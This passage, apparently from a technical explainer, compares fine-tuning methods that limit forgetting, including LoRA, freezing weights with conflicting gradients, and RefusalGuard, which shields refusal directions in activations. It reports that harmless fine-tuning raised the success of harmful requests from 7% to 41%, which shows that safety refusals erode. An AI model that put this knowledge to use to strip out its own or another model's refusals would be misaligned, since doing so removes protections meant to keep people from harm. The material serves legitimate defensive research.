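The study didn't test refusals or the ability to follow instructions such as those in IFEval. CoQA answers are short, so a model that had begun to reply in single phrases could still score well.

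### When restriction only means learning less

A developer can always reduce forgetting by making the update smaller, so restricting which weights change is useful only if the model forgets less for the same number of facts learned. Training only the attention layers fails this test for factual correction because it taught the model only 1% of the new facts.

LoRA's advantage is doubtful too. In one setting of *RoCo-ACE* (2026), the model trained with LoRA drifted less from the initial model than the fully fine-tuned one, but it also learned slightly less, scoring 18.6% on the new knowledge compared with 20.1%. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty that discourages LoRA from changing the weights that most affect the model's old abilities. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but the model learned less or took longer to learn.

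In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more fairly, by matching the two on the number of questions learned. They trained a model on the benchmark questions it had missed, which are much like an error set, and counted how many of the others it forgot. With LoRA, the model forgot roughly as many as with full fine-tuning.

At each step, their own method multiplies two gradients for every weight, one from the missed questions and one from the questions the model had mastered. If the product is negative, changing that weight to correct the missed questions would raise the loss on the mastered ones, so the method freezes the weight. In the earlier example of gradient conflict, the factual gradient is (3, 1) and the opposing gradient is (−1, 2). The products are −3 and 2, so only the second weight moves. The other loss now falls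 by 2η, but the factual loss falls by η instead of 10η.

In real models the cost was much smaller. Yang and colleagues report these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, where it had missed about 680 questions and answered about 880 correctly:

| Method | Missed questions learned | Mastered questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 168 | 188 |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 164 | 178 |
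| Gradient projection | 128 | 6 |
| Freezing conflicting weights | 168 | 0 |

Standard fine-tuning on the model's errors left it with 20 fewer correct answers. Freezing the conflicting weights prevented this loss, but this result was measured on the same mastered questions that determined which weights to freeze. A developer who wanted to protect letters and refusals would need examples of them to compute the second gradient, and could use the same examples for replay.

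### Protecting the directions that carry refusals

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, restrict changes to the model's activations instead of its weights. Earlier research found that a few directions in a chat model's activations largely determine whether it refuses. RefusalGuard estimates these directions once, from the initial model, and then freezes all the original weights. Training adds a small learned edit δ to the activation h at chosen layers:

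δ = Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh),

where R and W have only a few rows and c is a short vector. Training minimises

L_task + λ · mean ‖Vᵀδ‖²,

where the columns of V are the refusal directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the first carries refusals. If the edit for the lighthouse question is (0.3, 0.8), the penalty is 0.09λ. It pushes 0.3 towards zero and leaves 0.8 free to teach the date.

The penalty uses only the training prompts, but it can also protect refusals of other prompts because every edit lies in the few directions given by the rows of R. If training makes those directions perpendicular to the refusal directions, no edit can change the refusal component at that layer. But later layers mix the components again, so the edit can still weaken a refusal.

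Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three harmless datasets. The middle columns give the range of success rates for harmful requests across three test sets.

| Training data | Harmful requests, LoRA | Harmful requests, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
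| General instructions | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

Neither plain LoRA nor editing activations with the weights frozen preserved refusals here. In a separate test, the protection came from the penalty. Harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time before training and 41% after training without the penalty (λ = 0). The rate was 12% with λ = 0.1 and back to 7% with λ = 0.5, while the usefulness score fell from 78.1% to 74.9%.

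These comparisons don't include the initial model's task accuracy, so it's less clear how much the protected model learned. Goel and colleagues measured 79.4% on school mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning. If the two tests are comparable, RefusalGuard's 79.3% could mean that the model learned almost nothing. Asif and Amiri didn't teach the model facts it lacked, and they didn't report how often it refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

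### What each restriction needs to know

The methods differ in how much a developer must know about the behaviour to be kept.

| Method | Examples of the behaviour to keep | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | A choice of rank and layers |
| Weight restoration | None to reset weights | Initial weights, and a test to choose the share to reset |
| Merging | None to merge | Initial weights, and a test to choose the scale |
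| Freezing conflicting weights | Questions the model has mastered | A second gradient during training |
| RefusalGuard | Requests that reveal the refusal directions | Access to activations |

Methods that need no examples are easy to apply, but they can't separate the weights that matter for refusals from those that don't. Restoration and merging also need examples in practice, because a developer who chooses the setting on factual questions alone may pick one that stops the model from following instructions. Testing several values of s takes little compute, since each requires only a weighted average and an evaluation, with no further training.

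RefusalGuard, by contrast, protects refusals specifically, but its penalty wouldn't stop the model from shortening every letter it writes to one sentence. Researchers usually find refusal directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. A developer who has gathered such requests could use them for replay instead, but Asif and Amiri didn't compare RefusalGuard with replay.
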